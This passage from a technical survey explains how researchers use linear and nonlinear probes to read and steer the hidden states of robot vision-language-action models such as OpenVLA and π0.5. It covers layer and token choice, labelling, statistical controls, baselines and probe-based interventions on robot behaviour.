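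Trying 33 layers and reporting the best one makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because the best score is partly luck. A cleaner procedure is to choose the layer on one set of rollouts and report its score on another. *SAFE* (2025), which trains failure detectors on VLA hidden states, does the same when it chooses how to combine tokens. It compares the options on tasks used to train the detector, then tests the chosen one on new tasks.

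The scale of the hidden states can also distort a comparison between layers. Many researchers first standardise each of the 4,096 inputs by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Jiang and colleagues did this when probing for the instructed object. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which probes a vision-language model, warns that without this step a probe's accuracy can depend more on the size of the activations than on what they encode. Lu and colleagues skipped it because their probes converged well without it. That may be fine for any one layer, but Buurmeijer and colleagues found that activations grow with depth in π0 and π0-FAST. If OpenVLA's do too, the same training settings may suit some of its layers better than others.

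### Choosing tokens

Unlike a language model, which has one kind of token to probe, OpenVLA has three: image patches, pieces of the instruction and action tokens. Joining the 256 image vectors end to end would produce 1,048,576 inputs per statement, far too many for a probe trained on 50 episodes. The usual solution is to average the vectors, which leaves 4,096 inputs.

Buurmeijer and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in the backbone's input. They stated their assumption that the average keeps most of the relevant information. From these averages, they predicted the gripper's position well but motion commands less accurately, both in OpenVLA and in the other models. Averaging discards which patch each vector came from. It also dilutes small objects, since a bowl that covers four patches contributes less than 2% of the average. A researcher who cares about small objects could instead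 average within each of 16 blocks of the image, which would preserve a coarse layout but give the probe 65,536 inputs.

The choice of token also limits what a probe can find. In OpenVLA, each token attends only to earlier tokens, and the image patches come before the instruction, so the patches' hidden states can't depend on which object the instruction names at any layer. The instruction tokens come later and can combine information from the image and the instruction. In π0 and π0.5, image and instruction tokens exchange information in both directions, so the image tokens may also encode the named object. In either case, averaging over all tokens is likely to obscure the named object, because image patches greatly outnumber words. To read the instructed object, Jiang and colleagues averaged over the instruction tokens alone.

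Li and colleagues had already found that a probe's accuracy can depend on which position in a text it reads. In transcripts of a text-based game, a probe on BART recovered the complete game state 49.6% of the time when it read the first mention of each object, and 55.1% when it read the last. The last mention comes after more of the events that the model has to track.

Action tokens pose a different problem because OpenVLA receives the first six as input before it generates the seventh. A probe on that last token may simply be reading back the command the model has just produced. This doesn't matter for some purposes, and *SAFE* compares the first token, the last, the average and a combination of the first and last. Buurmeijer and colleagues avoided the issue by recording the hidden states before the model generated any action token.

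### Backbone, action expert and refinement step

Models with an action expert also require choosing how to combine vectors across actions and across refinement steps. With 50 actions and ten refinement steps, a single layer of π0's expert produces 500 vectors for each chunk of movement. *SAFE* reads these just before the expert converts them into a direction of change, and combines them separately along each of the two dimensions.

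The refinement step matters because two runs on the same image start from different noise and so produce different hidden states. By the last step, the expert's input is close to a finished action, and a probe may mostly be reading that action. A probe trained on one step should read the same step when the robot is running.

Many researchers read only the backbone, which gives the same hidden states every time for the same input. Buurmeijer and colleagues did this, and so did Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, a study of π0.5. Both groups leave the expert to future work. Their probes therefore miss anything the expert computes from the backbone's information, the robot's state or the unfinished action.

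The two designs also differ in which backbone layers can influence the movement directly. OpenVLA computes its action tokens from the final layer, so information in a middle layer can affect the movement only through the later layers. In π0, each layer of the expert attends to the matching layer of the backbone, so information that disappears before the last layer may already have reached the expert. Someone who probed only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the expert never received it.

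### Labels on real robots

A real robot records its joint angles, gripper opening and commands, but unlike a simulator, it does not record whether the cup is on the saucer. Buurmeijer and colleagues mostly compared models on robot states and commands, which their datasets already contained. They list the need for labelled data as a limitation of the method.

One way around this is to use coarser labels. *SAFE* needs only a success or failure label for each rollout to train its detector. But to measure how quickly the detector reacts, people had to watch the videos and mark when each failure began. That moment was clear when the robot broke something, but much less clear when the arm froze and might have recovered, or when it kept missing the same grasp until time ran out.

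To train their probes, Bhardwaj and colleagues labelled each step $t$ of a successful $T$-step demonstration with the fraction of time remaining, $1 - t/T$. Step 50 of a 200-step demonstration gets 0.75. These labels can be computed without watching the recording, which let the team train probes on a real Franka arm with 360 demonstrations. The label equates progress with elapsed time, so it keeps falling even if the operator pauses.

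The recordings can also supply the probe's target. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, used recorded images from real robots and trained ridge probes to predict the content of the previous camera frame. They wanted to show that the hidden states lacked certain information. One unsuccessful probe would have been weak evidence for that, so they tried 81 combinations of layer, averaging method, target and penalty, and reported the highest score.

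### What the probes found in OpenVLA

Lu and colleagues expected the earlier layers to encode object states best, because these states depend on basic visual and spatial properties. They expected the later layers to encode action states best, once the model had combined the image with the instruction.

The probes' accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers for both object and action states. Layer 0 was clearly worse on every template. Among the other layers, there was no sign of the predicted order, and object states were no easier to read in the early layers than in the late ones.

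Lu and colleagues attribute this to their data. Apart from the two black bowls, every object starts in the same place in all ten tasks, so most spatial relations hardly vary. The robot always picks up a black bowl and takes it to the plate. This may have made the classification so easy that almost any layer could support it, which would hide a real difference between layers. They conclude that testing their predictions requires more varied objects, layouts and goals.

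This explanation is plausible, and the labels probably added to the problem. In these tasks, the correct next destination depends almost entirely on where the bowl is and whether the gripper holds it. A probe can therefore predict should-move-towards well from a layer that encodes those two facts, even if the model has not yet begun to plan a movement. The predicted order may also not exist in OpenVLA's language model. The image passes through two complete vision encoders before reaching the language model, so spatial relations could be available almost from the start.

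Lu and colleagues suggest that the result for layer 0 is weak because this layer encodes only low-level features, but they do not specify which token's hidden state the probes read, so the result is hard to interpret. If it was the last token of the prompt, its layer-0 vector is the same in every frame, because attention has not yet added any information from the image. The probe could then learn only how often each statement is true. If Lu and colleagues instead averaged over the image tokens, layer 0 would already contain the output of the vision encoders, and a low score would be evidence about how the model represents a scene.

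### Sending the decoded statements to DIARC

Lu and colleagues built the probes to connect OpenVLA to DIARC, a cognitive architecture, which is a program that stores explicit beliefs about the world and reasons about them with rules. Such programs are dependable within their rules but rigid, whereas a VLA can handle many situations but produces no readable description of them. If a probe can turn the VLA's hidden states into statements, DIARC can apply its rules to them.

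In the combined system, the user picks a command in DIARC's interface, and DIARC sends it to OpenVLA. At every step of the task, two probes read the layers that had scored best for object states and action states. A DIARC component converts their zeros and ones into statements such as grasped(bowl_1) and updates DIARC's beliefs. A screen shows the camera image, updated about five times a second, beside the current statements. New statements appear in green, and those that have just become false appear in red. After the task, the user can move a slider back through the episode to see the probes' outputs at each moment.

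DIARC could use these beliefs to check whether the robot has completed a sub-goal, or to detect contradictions, such as a bowl reported to be both on the plate and in the drawer. The policy may have misperceived the scene, or the probe may have misread a policy that perceived it correctly. DIARC would still have to determine which error occurred, because each requires a different response.

Lu and colleagues show that the connection works in simulation, but they do not measure whether it makes the robot more reliable. They leave to future work the step in which DIARC intervenes when the beliefs conflict. Such an intervention would matter most when OpenVLA is failing, but they trained their probes only on episodes in which it succeeded.

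## Controls that show whether a probe's score means anything

Most of the probes on OpenVLA scored above 90%, but a probe can score that high even if the model has learned nothing about the property being probed. One label may be much more common than the others, the probe may have memorised its training episodes, or the answer may be visible in the camera image. There are controls that can detect each of these problems.

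### Base rates

Lu and colleagues report plain accuracy and did not balance their labels. They argue that their filter for nearly constant statements removed the most extreme imbalance. But the filter keeps a statement that is true in 2% of frames, and a probe that always answers "false" would score 98% on that statement.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by scoring the true and false cases separately and averaging the two results:

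$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{true cases it gets right}}{\text{all true cases}} + \frac{\text{false cases it gets right}}{\text{all false cases}}\right).$$

A probe that always answers "false" classifies 0% of the true cases and 100% of the false ones correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Plain accuracy can rank a useless probe above a good one. In an invented test set of 1,000 frames, the statement is true in 20. A probe that finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 has a plain accuracy of 94.9%, below the 98% for always answering "false". Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%. But only 18 of its 67 alarms are correct, which matters a lot if the robot is meant to stop whenever the probe fires.

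When the event a probe detects is rare, AUROC alone can make the probe look much more useful than it is. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports both AUROC and AUPRC for a linear probe meant to detect the steps just before OpenVLA fails. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive step above a random negative one, was 0.972. Its AUPRC, which averages the share of correct alarms across alarm thresholds, was only 0.352. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 however rare the positive steps are, but an AUPRC equal to their share of all steps.

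Chance also differs between properties. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) probed seven VLAs for twelve object properties and subtracted chance from each balanced accuracy. For mass, the task was to pick the heavier of two objects, so chance was 50% and the maximum score was +0.50. With ten categories, chance would be 10% and the maximum score +0.90. When the probes read the words that name the object, semantic category scored +0.41 and mass +0.19, but part of that gap may come from the different maximum scores. Price, which scored +0.30, is a fairer comparison with mass because both use the same paired test.

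### Probe capacity and correlated frames

A linear probe on OpenVLA has 4,097 parameters per statement, so it can fit any labelling of 4,097 training points, including a random one, unless the points line up in some special way.

Robot data contain fewer independent examples than frames. Fifty episodes of 100 steps each would supply 5,000 frames, but whether the bowl is on the plate may change only once per episode. The probe for that statement therefore has closer to 50 independent examples than 5,000, and with 50 it has about 80 parameters per example.

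Correlation between frames from the same episode also makes test scores look more certain than they are. Suppose a probe is right on 90% of 1,000 test frames from ten episodes. If the frames were independent, the standard error would be about one percentage point. If the probe instead gets every frame right in nine episodes and every frame wrong in the tenth, the standard error is more than nine points.

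In *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) count each starting state of the simulator as one example, however many frames or repeat runs it produces. They resample whole starting states to get confidence intervals. Comparisons between objects need similar care. Xu tested 780 pairs from one dataset, but these came from only 40 objects.

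### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may succeed even on unseen episodes by memorising something they share with the training episodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve this way. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, using part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word with one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb.

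For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Run" might always count as an adjective. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang then subtracted one accuracy from the other:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

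| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on real tags but by over 21 points on random ones, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity, which is accuracy on real tags minus accuracy on random ones, can also reverse a comparison between layers. Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its accuracy may be higher because individual words are easier to recognise there.

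In robot data, recurring tasks and time steps can take the place of word types. To build a control for grasped(bowl_1), a researcher could divide each LIBERO-Spatial task into ten stretches of time and toss a weighted coin to label each of the 100 combinations of task and stretch true or false. Steps 20 to 29 of the third task might then be labeled true in every episode, whatever the gripper was doing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind for language models, with one random label for each position in a chain of reasoning.

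In an invented example, a probe on layer 10 has a balanced accuracy of 94% on the real grasp labels and 88% on the random ones, while a probe on layer 20 has 91% and 60%. Selectivity is 6 points at layer 10 and 31 at layer 20. The layer-10 probe is more accurate, but it could have reached most of that accuracy using only the task and the time. Layer 20 gives better evidence that the hidden states distinguish a held bowl from one on the table. This control works only if the test tasks also appear in training, since a probe cannot predict the random labels of a task it was not trained on.

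Some researchers shuffle all the labels. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) did this for probes on a vision-language model, and the probes performed poorly. But even a probe that is good at memorising cannot predict a label drawn separately for each unseen image. Shuffling can therefore reveal a mistake in the evaluation, such as a wrongly calculated chance level, but it reveals little about a probe's capacity to memorise.

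A stricter shuffle exchanges real labels only between examples at the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* includes this control too, and all 50 of its main probes beat it. For a robot, one would exchange labels between episodes of the same task at the same time step. A probe that beats this control must be using more than the task and the time step. Researchers use matched pairs to test probes for progress and success on the same principle.

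Some researchers dispute selectivity as a way to choose probes. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since much of knowing a language is memory. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its method learned random tags with 74% accuracy, although another test had rated that method the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

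That objection also applies to robots. If the task and time are very easy to read from a layer, even a simple probe will learn random labels attached to them. Low selectivity shows that the probe could have relied on task and time, but not that it did so when it learned the real labels.

### The camera image as a baseline

The control that matters most for a VLA concerns its input, because the camera image usually contains the property already. Pimentel and colleagues show with a standard result, the data-processing inequality, that a network's hidden states cannot hold more information about a property than the input does. For a VLA this becomes

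$$I(Y; H) \le I(Y; X),$$

where $Y$ is the property, $H$ the hidden states and $X$ everything the model receives. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Researchers therefore have to compare the VLA with other ways of processing the same input.

In probing studies of language models, a simple baseline can account for most of a result. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, which represents each word in the context of its sentence, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector everywhere. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. On grammatical relations between words, where context ought to matter more, BERT's advantage was at most 12%.

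For a robot, researchers can train the same probe on several alternatives to the VLA's hidden states.

| Alternative input to the probe | What a clear win for the VLA rules out |
|---|---|
| Features from a plain image encoder, such as DINOv2 | Any good vision network makes the property just as easy to read |
| A random projection, which mixes the image values with random weights | The scenes vary so little that almost any summary of the image would do |
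| The same network with untrained weights | The architecture passes the information along without having learned anything |
| Joint positions and gripper opening | The robot's posture gives the property away |
| The original VLM | The property was just as easy to read before robot training |
| Word vectors for the instruction | The wording supplies the answer |

These baselines can be strong. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a random projection reached an $R^2$ of 0.39 on new tasks, compared with 0.55 for the best VLA features. On ELMo, the untrained network scored within a point of layer 1. Lu and colleagues report no image-encoder or random baseline, so their accuracies above 90% may largely reflect what any vision network would extract from those scenes.

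In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) used probes on embeddings as a baseline. Probes on OpenVLA's intermediate layers predicted changes in the scene better than the baseline did, and the researchers take this as evidence that the probes had not simply learned the changes on their own.

The original VLM is an especially useful control for claims about what robot training teaches. Xu gave each VLA and the VLM it was built from the same image and instruction. Probes on the words naming the object scored lower after robot training for 11 of the 12 properties, including mass (by 0.08) and fragility (by 0.10). Without this comparison, a reader might have concluded that the VLAs learned about mass from lifting things. On the image tokens, however, the score for mass rose by 0.08, so any conclusion has to specify which tokens the probe used.

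A comparison between a VLA and an image encoder favours the VLA if researchers report the best of 33 VLA layers but test only one output of the encoder. Xu avoided part of this problem by choosing each layer using the training objects and scoring it on other objects.

### What each kind of split tests

A baseline comparison is only as good as the test data, and researchers can hold out more than single frames or whole episodes.

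| Held out | What the test data still share with training | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | The same episodes, often the neighbouring frames | Very little, since memorising is enough |
| Whole episodes | The tasks and usually the scenes | The probe works on new attempts at familiar tasks |
| Whole scenes | The kinds of task and object | The probe does not depend on a familiar layout |
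| Whole tasks | The robot, the camera and often some objects | The probe works for goals it was not trained on |

Testing a probe on new tasks, rather than on new demonstrations of familiar tasks, can reverse the conclusion. Zhang, Nie and colleagues trained probes to predict a score for how close a robot was to success. On the RobotWin benchmark, a probe on π0.5's vision features had an $R^2$ of 0.87 on new demonstrations of familiar tasks but -0.85 on new tasks, which is far worse than guessing the average. Its predictions on the new tasks still ranked the frames slightly better than chance. The drop was smaller on LIBERO-Goal, where the $R^2$ for the best π0.5 features fell from 0.74 to 0.55.

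Separate episodes are also not always independent. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested their failure probe on different runs, but the runs shared tasks, starting states and a random seed. They therefore make no claim about new episodes. In both sets of runs, they had covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle. When they shifted the image instead, without retraining the probe, its AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.689. The probe had probably learned partly from something specific to the rectangle.

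The right split depends on the label, and it is not always the hardest one. A classifier that has never seen the label "ketchup" can't output it, so a test on new objects would not show whether the policy encodes the instructed object. Holding out scenes or wordings would make more sense. Mass and fragility labels apply to any object, so for those Xu could hold out 20% of the objects.

### Changing one thing at a time

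In ordinary recordings, a drawer opens as the arm pulls back, so a probe can estimate how far the drawer is open from the arm's position. Testing the probe on held-out episodes won't reveal this shortcut, because the drawer and arm move together in every episode.

Kim and colleagues separated them in a simulator. They trained ridge probes on frozen features from OpenVLA and SmolVLA, a smaller open model, using ordinary recordings. They then tested each probe on 12 new starting states, each with six drawer positions combined with four robot poses. Their measure is the gain,

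$$g = \frac{\hat{y}_{\text{last}} - \hat{y}_{\text{first}}}{y_{\text{last}} - y_{\text{first}}},$$

where $y$ is the real drawer position, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, and the robot's pose stays fixed. A gain of 1 means that the prediction moves exactly as far as the drawer, and 0 means that it doesn't move.

The OpenVLA probe was off by 3.9 mm on ordinary recordings and by 75.9 mm in the controlled test. Its gain was 0.15, so when the drawer moved 100 mm, the prediction moved about 15 mm. The gain for a tap's rotation was 0.05. Nonlinear probes and probes on plain image encoders had the same problem.

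Part of the error probably comes from unfamiliar combinations of arm and drawer. When Kim and colleagues replaced 36 ordinary training images with 36 controlled ones, the error on controlled images fell and the gain moved closer to 1, but the error on ordinary recordings rose. The features evidently held more information about the drawer than the first probe had learned to use. The pattern didn't hold for a loose mug, whose position the probe got wrong by 128 mm even on ordinary recordings.

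The equivalent control for the instructed object is to change only the words. Jiang and colleagues named six different target objects for each scene in LIBERO-Object, keeping the picture and the robot's starting pose fixed. If all six targets are equally common, a probe that uses only the scene is right one time in six. But the instruction still names the object, so a high score may show only that the word can still be read from the layer.

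### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe can fail even when the information is present. Suppose one number in a hidden state is +1 when the gripper is on the right of the table and -1 when it is on the left, and another number encodes the bowl's side in the same way. Together they determine whether the gripper and bowl are on the same side. But a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, while a small network with one hidden layer can get all four. Linear probes can also fail because they read the wrong token or have too little training data.

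Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the strongest probe they can train. In their notation, where $T$ is the property and $R$ the representation,

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before looking at the representation, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's cross-entropy, its average loss on the labels. A better probe has a lower loss, so it gives a higher, tighter lower bound on the information the representation carries about the property. On this view, a probe that finds the information is no different from one that learns the task.

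This argument is convincing if the question is how much information the hidden states contain. But from the same argument, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe reveals nothing specific to the representation, because BERT's hidden states preserve all the information in the sentence. A sufficiently powerful probe on a VLA could likewise act as its own vision system and work out the bowl's position from scratch. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may show how accessible information is, and they call for a more rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

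*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This measure reflects how hard the labels are to extract as well as how accurately the probe predicts them. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that the choice between linear and nonlinear probes depends on the property being probed. Nonlinear probes added almost no accuracy for part-of-speech tags. For grammatical links between words, they raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3%, but their selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real labels and on random control labels, was near zero.

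A linear probe with input baselines is probably the better choice for most claims about what a VLA has made easy to read. A claim that information is absent also needs stronger probes. For example, Liao and Cao's 81 ridge probes for the previous camera frame were all linear, so they could have missed a nonlinear trace of it.

None of these controls shows that the policy uses the information a probe reads. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that the model and the probe learn separately, so the probe's score shows only a correlation between the hidden states and the property. He describes experiments in which researchers trained language models on data where a property never varied. The property could not help with the task, yet a probe could still learn to predict it. In other experiments, researchers removed a property that probes could read well, and the model's performance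 did not necessarily drop much.

### What to report with a probing result

Belinkov does not expect every study to run every control. For a VLA, a reader can judge a probe's score if the researchers report:

- how common each label is, with balanced accuracy, and AUPRC for rare events
- the number of independent episodes or starting states, and confidence intervals based on them
- what they held out, and which layer and tokens they chose on which data
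- the same probe's scores on an image encoder, a random projection or untrained network, joint positions and the original VLM
- the score on random labels tied to the task and time
- for a claim of absence, the nonlinear probes they tried and a case in which the same method does find the property
- for a claim of use, what the robot did when they changed the hidden states

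## Reading physical state, motion and the effects of actions

Researchers have probed VLAs for the robot's current position and next motor command, and more recently for what will happen next, including how a particular movement would affect the objects on the table. Some probes score highly on these predictions, but it is hard to tell whether the VLA itself computes the prediction or the probe has learned to make it from a good description of the scene in the VLA's internal layers.

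### Positions and motor commands

Buurmeijer and colleagues probed four models for 14 quantities. Seven describe the robot's state: the gripper's position along three axes, its three angles and how far open it is. The other seven are the matching motor commands. They ran π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on recordings from LIBERO and from DROID, a collection of demonstrations on real robots, and OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, another real-robot collection. Each score is for the best layer for that quantity, measured on a held-out tenth of the data.

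Probes predicted the gripper's position with an $R^2$ between 0.81 and 1.00, and its orientation with an $R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.99. They were almost always right about whether the gripper was open. They scored much lower on motor commands than on the robot's state. The motor command scores also fell by about a third from LIBERO to DROID, while the state scores barely changed.

Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that the LIBERO policies learned a fairly rigid mapping from state to action, whereas people controlling a real robot respond to the same situation in different ways. A probe trained on squared error can only average those responses. Command labels from real robots are also noisier, so a low probe score doesn't necessarily mean that the hidden states encode motion less linearly.

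The baselines were the average value for continuous quantities and 50% accuracy for the gripper's binary ones. Both baselines are easy to beat, because the arm is usually visible in the image and some models also receive the robot's own measurements. If a measurement enters the backbone as input, a probe that recovers it shows only that the network has retained it.

### Is OpenVLA harder to read than π0.5?

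In their ICML abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues report that action-relevant features are "poorly linearly separable" in OpenVLA but accurately recovered from π0.5. This seems to conflict with the results of Lu and colleagues, whose probes scored above 90% on OpenVLA for object and grasp states.

The fuller paper, which covers four models, no longer supports such a sharp contrast. It reports that states and actions were linearly readable in every model, and that the gap between simulated and real data was larger than any gap between architectures. π0.5 still had the highest average score for continuous quantities, but not for the gripper's binary quantities.

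Most of the remaining disagreement probably arises because the two studies probed for different things. Lu and colleagues' action states, such as "should move towards the plate", follow almost entirely from the object states. A motor command specifies how far to move along each axis in the next fraction of a second, and many different commands are compatible with moving towards the plate. The results agree where the targets were similar, since the state of the gripper or its grasp could be read from OpenVLA in both studies.

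The datasets also differ, as Lu and colleagues used simulated scenes that hardly varied, while BridgeData V2 contains real scenes that vary more. The difference in metrics makes the gap look larger, because unbalanced labels can inflate accuracy but not $R^2$.

The tests of OpenVLA and π0.5 used different inputs and labels, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenVLA received one image and no measurements from the robot, and its probes had to predict single-step commands. For models that output chunks of commands, Buurmeijer and colleagues averaged the commands over each chunk, which removes some of the jitter that no probe could predict. I would not take the difference in results as evidence about the two designs until someone has tested both on the same recordings, with the same inputs and labels.

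### Changing the movement through the probe's reading

Buurmeijer and colleagues also used their probes to alter what the robot did. Suppose a probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ gives a reading $r$ from the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, and the reading should not exceed $r_{\max}$. The smallest change to $\mathbf{h}$ that brings the reading down to the limit is

$$\Delta\mathbf{h} = (r_{\max} - r)\,\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}.$$

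With two hidden values and weights of 3 and 4, $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$ is 25. To lower the reading from 12 to 7, the formula changes the values by -0.6 and -0.8, which changes the reading by $3(-0.6) + 4(-0.8) = -5$. If the reading is already within the limit, the formula leaves the values unchanged.

This guarantees that the probe gives the new reading, but not that the robot's behaviour changes. The researchers therefore first shifted the activations of single layers in π0 and π0-FAST along the probe directions by increasing amounts, across 50 LIBERO episodes. The average motor commands changed by graded amounts in a generally consistent order, though the gripper responded less regularly.

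They then let π0.5 act with the intervention switched on. For these tests, the probes predicted properties of a whole rollout, such as how high the robot would lift an object or where it would grasp it. In LIBERO-Spatial, the researchers required the lift to stay below 10 cm or to reach at least 20 cm. The intervention greatly increased the share of rollouts that met the requirement, and the robot still completed most of its tasks. Putting the requirement into the instruction had little effect. When the researchers drew up to 100 candidate movements from the policy and picked the best, fewer than 10% of rollouts met either limit. Clipping the motor commands also worked well, so limiting the height of a lift does not require hidden states.

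Clipping is much less useful for choosing a grasp or an object. The next table gives the share of rollouts that showed the desired behaviour, based on 100 simulated rollouts for the bottle and 50 real-robot rollouts for each of the others. Value vectors are an earlier steering method that overwrites selected activations.

| Desired behaviour | Unmodified π0.5 | Changed instruction | Value vectors | Probe-based change |
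|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These results show more than a decoding score would, because the robot's behaviour changed in the requested direction and it still grasped objects competently. But the unmodified policy already produced the requested behaviour in 14% to 52% of rollouts, so the intervention may work by making one of several learned movements more likely. The results do not show that π0.5 represents the fork as dangerous. The blender and oven tests also counted only picking up the object, not finishing the task.

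### A readable quantity that did not steer the robot

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, had less success with the same kind of intervention. They probed π0.5 for the fraction of a demonstration remaining, using VLABench, a simulated benchmark with ten tasks and 500 demonstrations per task. A linear probe on the first layer of the backbone's language model reached an $R^2$ of 0.95.

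One baseline, a set of nonlinear probes trained on shuffled labels, did much worse than the same probes trained on real labels. Progress could also be read from another baseline, the original PaliGemma, but clearly less well than from three π models, one of which had not yet trained on VLABench. Large-scale robot training therefore seems to make progress easier to read, and fine-tuning seems to add little further gain.

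The probe was probably relying on the image alone. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed "pear" to "apple" in the instruction but kept the same image, the predicted progress hardly changed. They trained another probe, at layer 10, on examples in which a changed instruction always counted as no progress. This probe responded to the new noun, but its $R^2$ on ordinary data fell to 0.33. In a related test, the policy itself reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes despite the new noun.

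To test steering, Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the first layer's progress reading forward by a fifth of an episode. Probes at the later layers gave the same readings as before, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those demonstrated a fifth of an episode later. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one direction, one layer and one strength. The camera image also still showed the earlier moment, which might have kept even a policy that relied on progress from skipping ahead.

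### Predicting how the scene will change

All of these probes read the present situation or a property of the attempt as a whole. Molinari and colleagues instead asked whether OpenVLA's hidden states predict how the scene is about to change. For each step $t$, they averaged the model's input vectors for the image patches into one vector, $\mathbf{e}_t$. The probe had to predict

$$\Delta\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{e}_{t+K} - \mathbf{e}_t$$

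from a hidden state at step $t$, with $K$ set to 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. They chose the difference because two successive images are nearly identical, so a probe could predict $\mathbf{e}_{t+1}$ well by copying $\mathbf{e}_t$. The data came from 400 LIBERO episodes with 66,931 steps. The table shows the $R^2$ of the best probe on test data.

| Suite | 1 step ahead | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
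| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| LIBERO-Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| LIBERO-Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Scores rise with the interval because most of the change over a single step is noise. Probes with access to hidden states beat the main baseline, a probe that received only $\mathbf{e}_t$, for every suite and interval. Some of the winning probes also received $\mathbf{e}_t$, but the comparison is fair because they could win only if the hidden states added information beyond $\mathbf{e}_t$. Shuffling the labels removed all predictive ability. The middle layers gave the best results. Nonlinear probes were never significantly better than linear ones, though 400 episodes may be too few to train nonlinear probes well.

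Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, meaning a representation of how states of the world follow one another. They found little evidence of one in an early checkpoint, which suggests that it develops during training. Their baseline supports the narrower claim that OpenVLA's layers make the coming change in state easier to predict than the input vectors do.

This result is much weaker evidence that the model predicts the effects of its own actions. The hidden states are averages over OpenVLA's image patches, so they cannot depend on the instruction or on any action chosen in response to it. The probe also receives no candidate action, so it cannot predict what would happen if the robot did something unusual. It may have learned what usually happens next in a LIBERO scene, such as the bowl going down when the gripper holds it just above a plate.

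### Making the probe depend on the action

Jeong and colleagues put the candidate action into the probe. Their question is what a physical quantity will be after the robot carries out a particular sequence of movements, whether or not the policy would have chosen it. They call the quantity linearly readable in this sense if

$$\psi(F_u(x)) = \langle \lambda(x), \gamma_\psi(u) \rangle.$$

Here $x$ is the physical state of the robot and the objects, $u$ is the candidate sequence of motor commands, and $F_u(x)$ is the state after the robot carries out $u$. The function $\psi$ picks out one number from a state, such as the height of a cup. $\lambda(x)$ is the VLA's hidden state, and $\gamma_\psi(u)$ is a vector of probe weights that depends on $u$. The angle brackets denote a dot product, as in any linear probe.

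Suppose the hidden state contains just three numbers: a constant 1, the cup's current height in centimetres, and a value that is 1 if the gripper holds the cup and 0 if not. For the action "raise the gripper by 5 cm", the weights that predict the cup's new height are 0, 1 and 5.

| Situation | Hidden state | Predicted height after raising the gripper 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Cup at 10 cm, in the gripper | (1, 10, 1) | 0 + 10 + 5 = 15 cm |
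| Cup at 10 cm, on a shelf | (1, 10, 0) | 0 + 10 + 0 = 10 cm |

For "lower the gripper by 3 cm", the weights become 0, 1 and -3, and the prediction for the cup in the gripper is 7 cm. A static probe has a single set of weights, here 0, 1 and 0, so it gives 10 cm whatever the robot is about to do.

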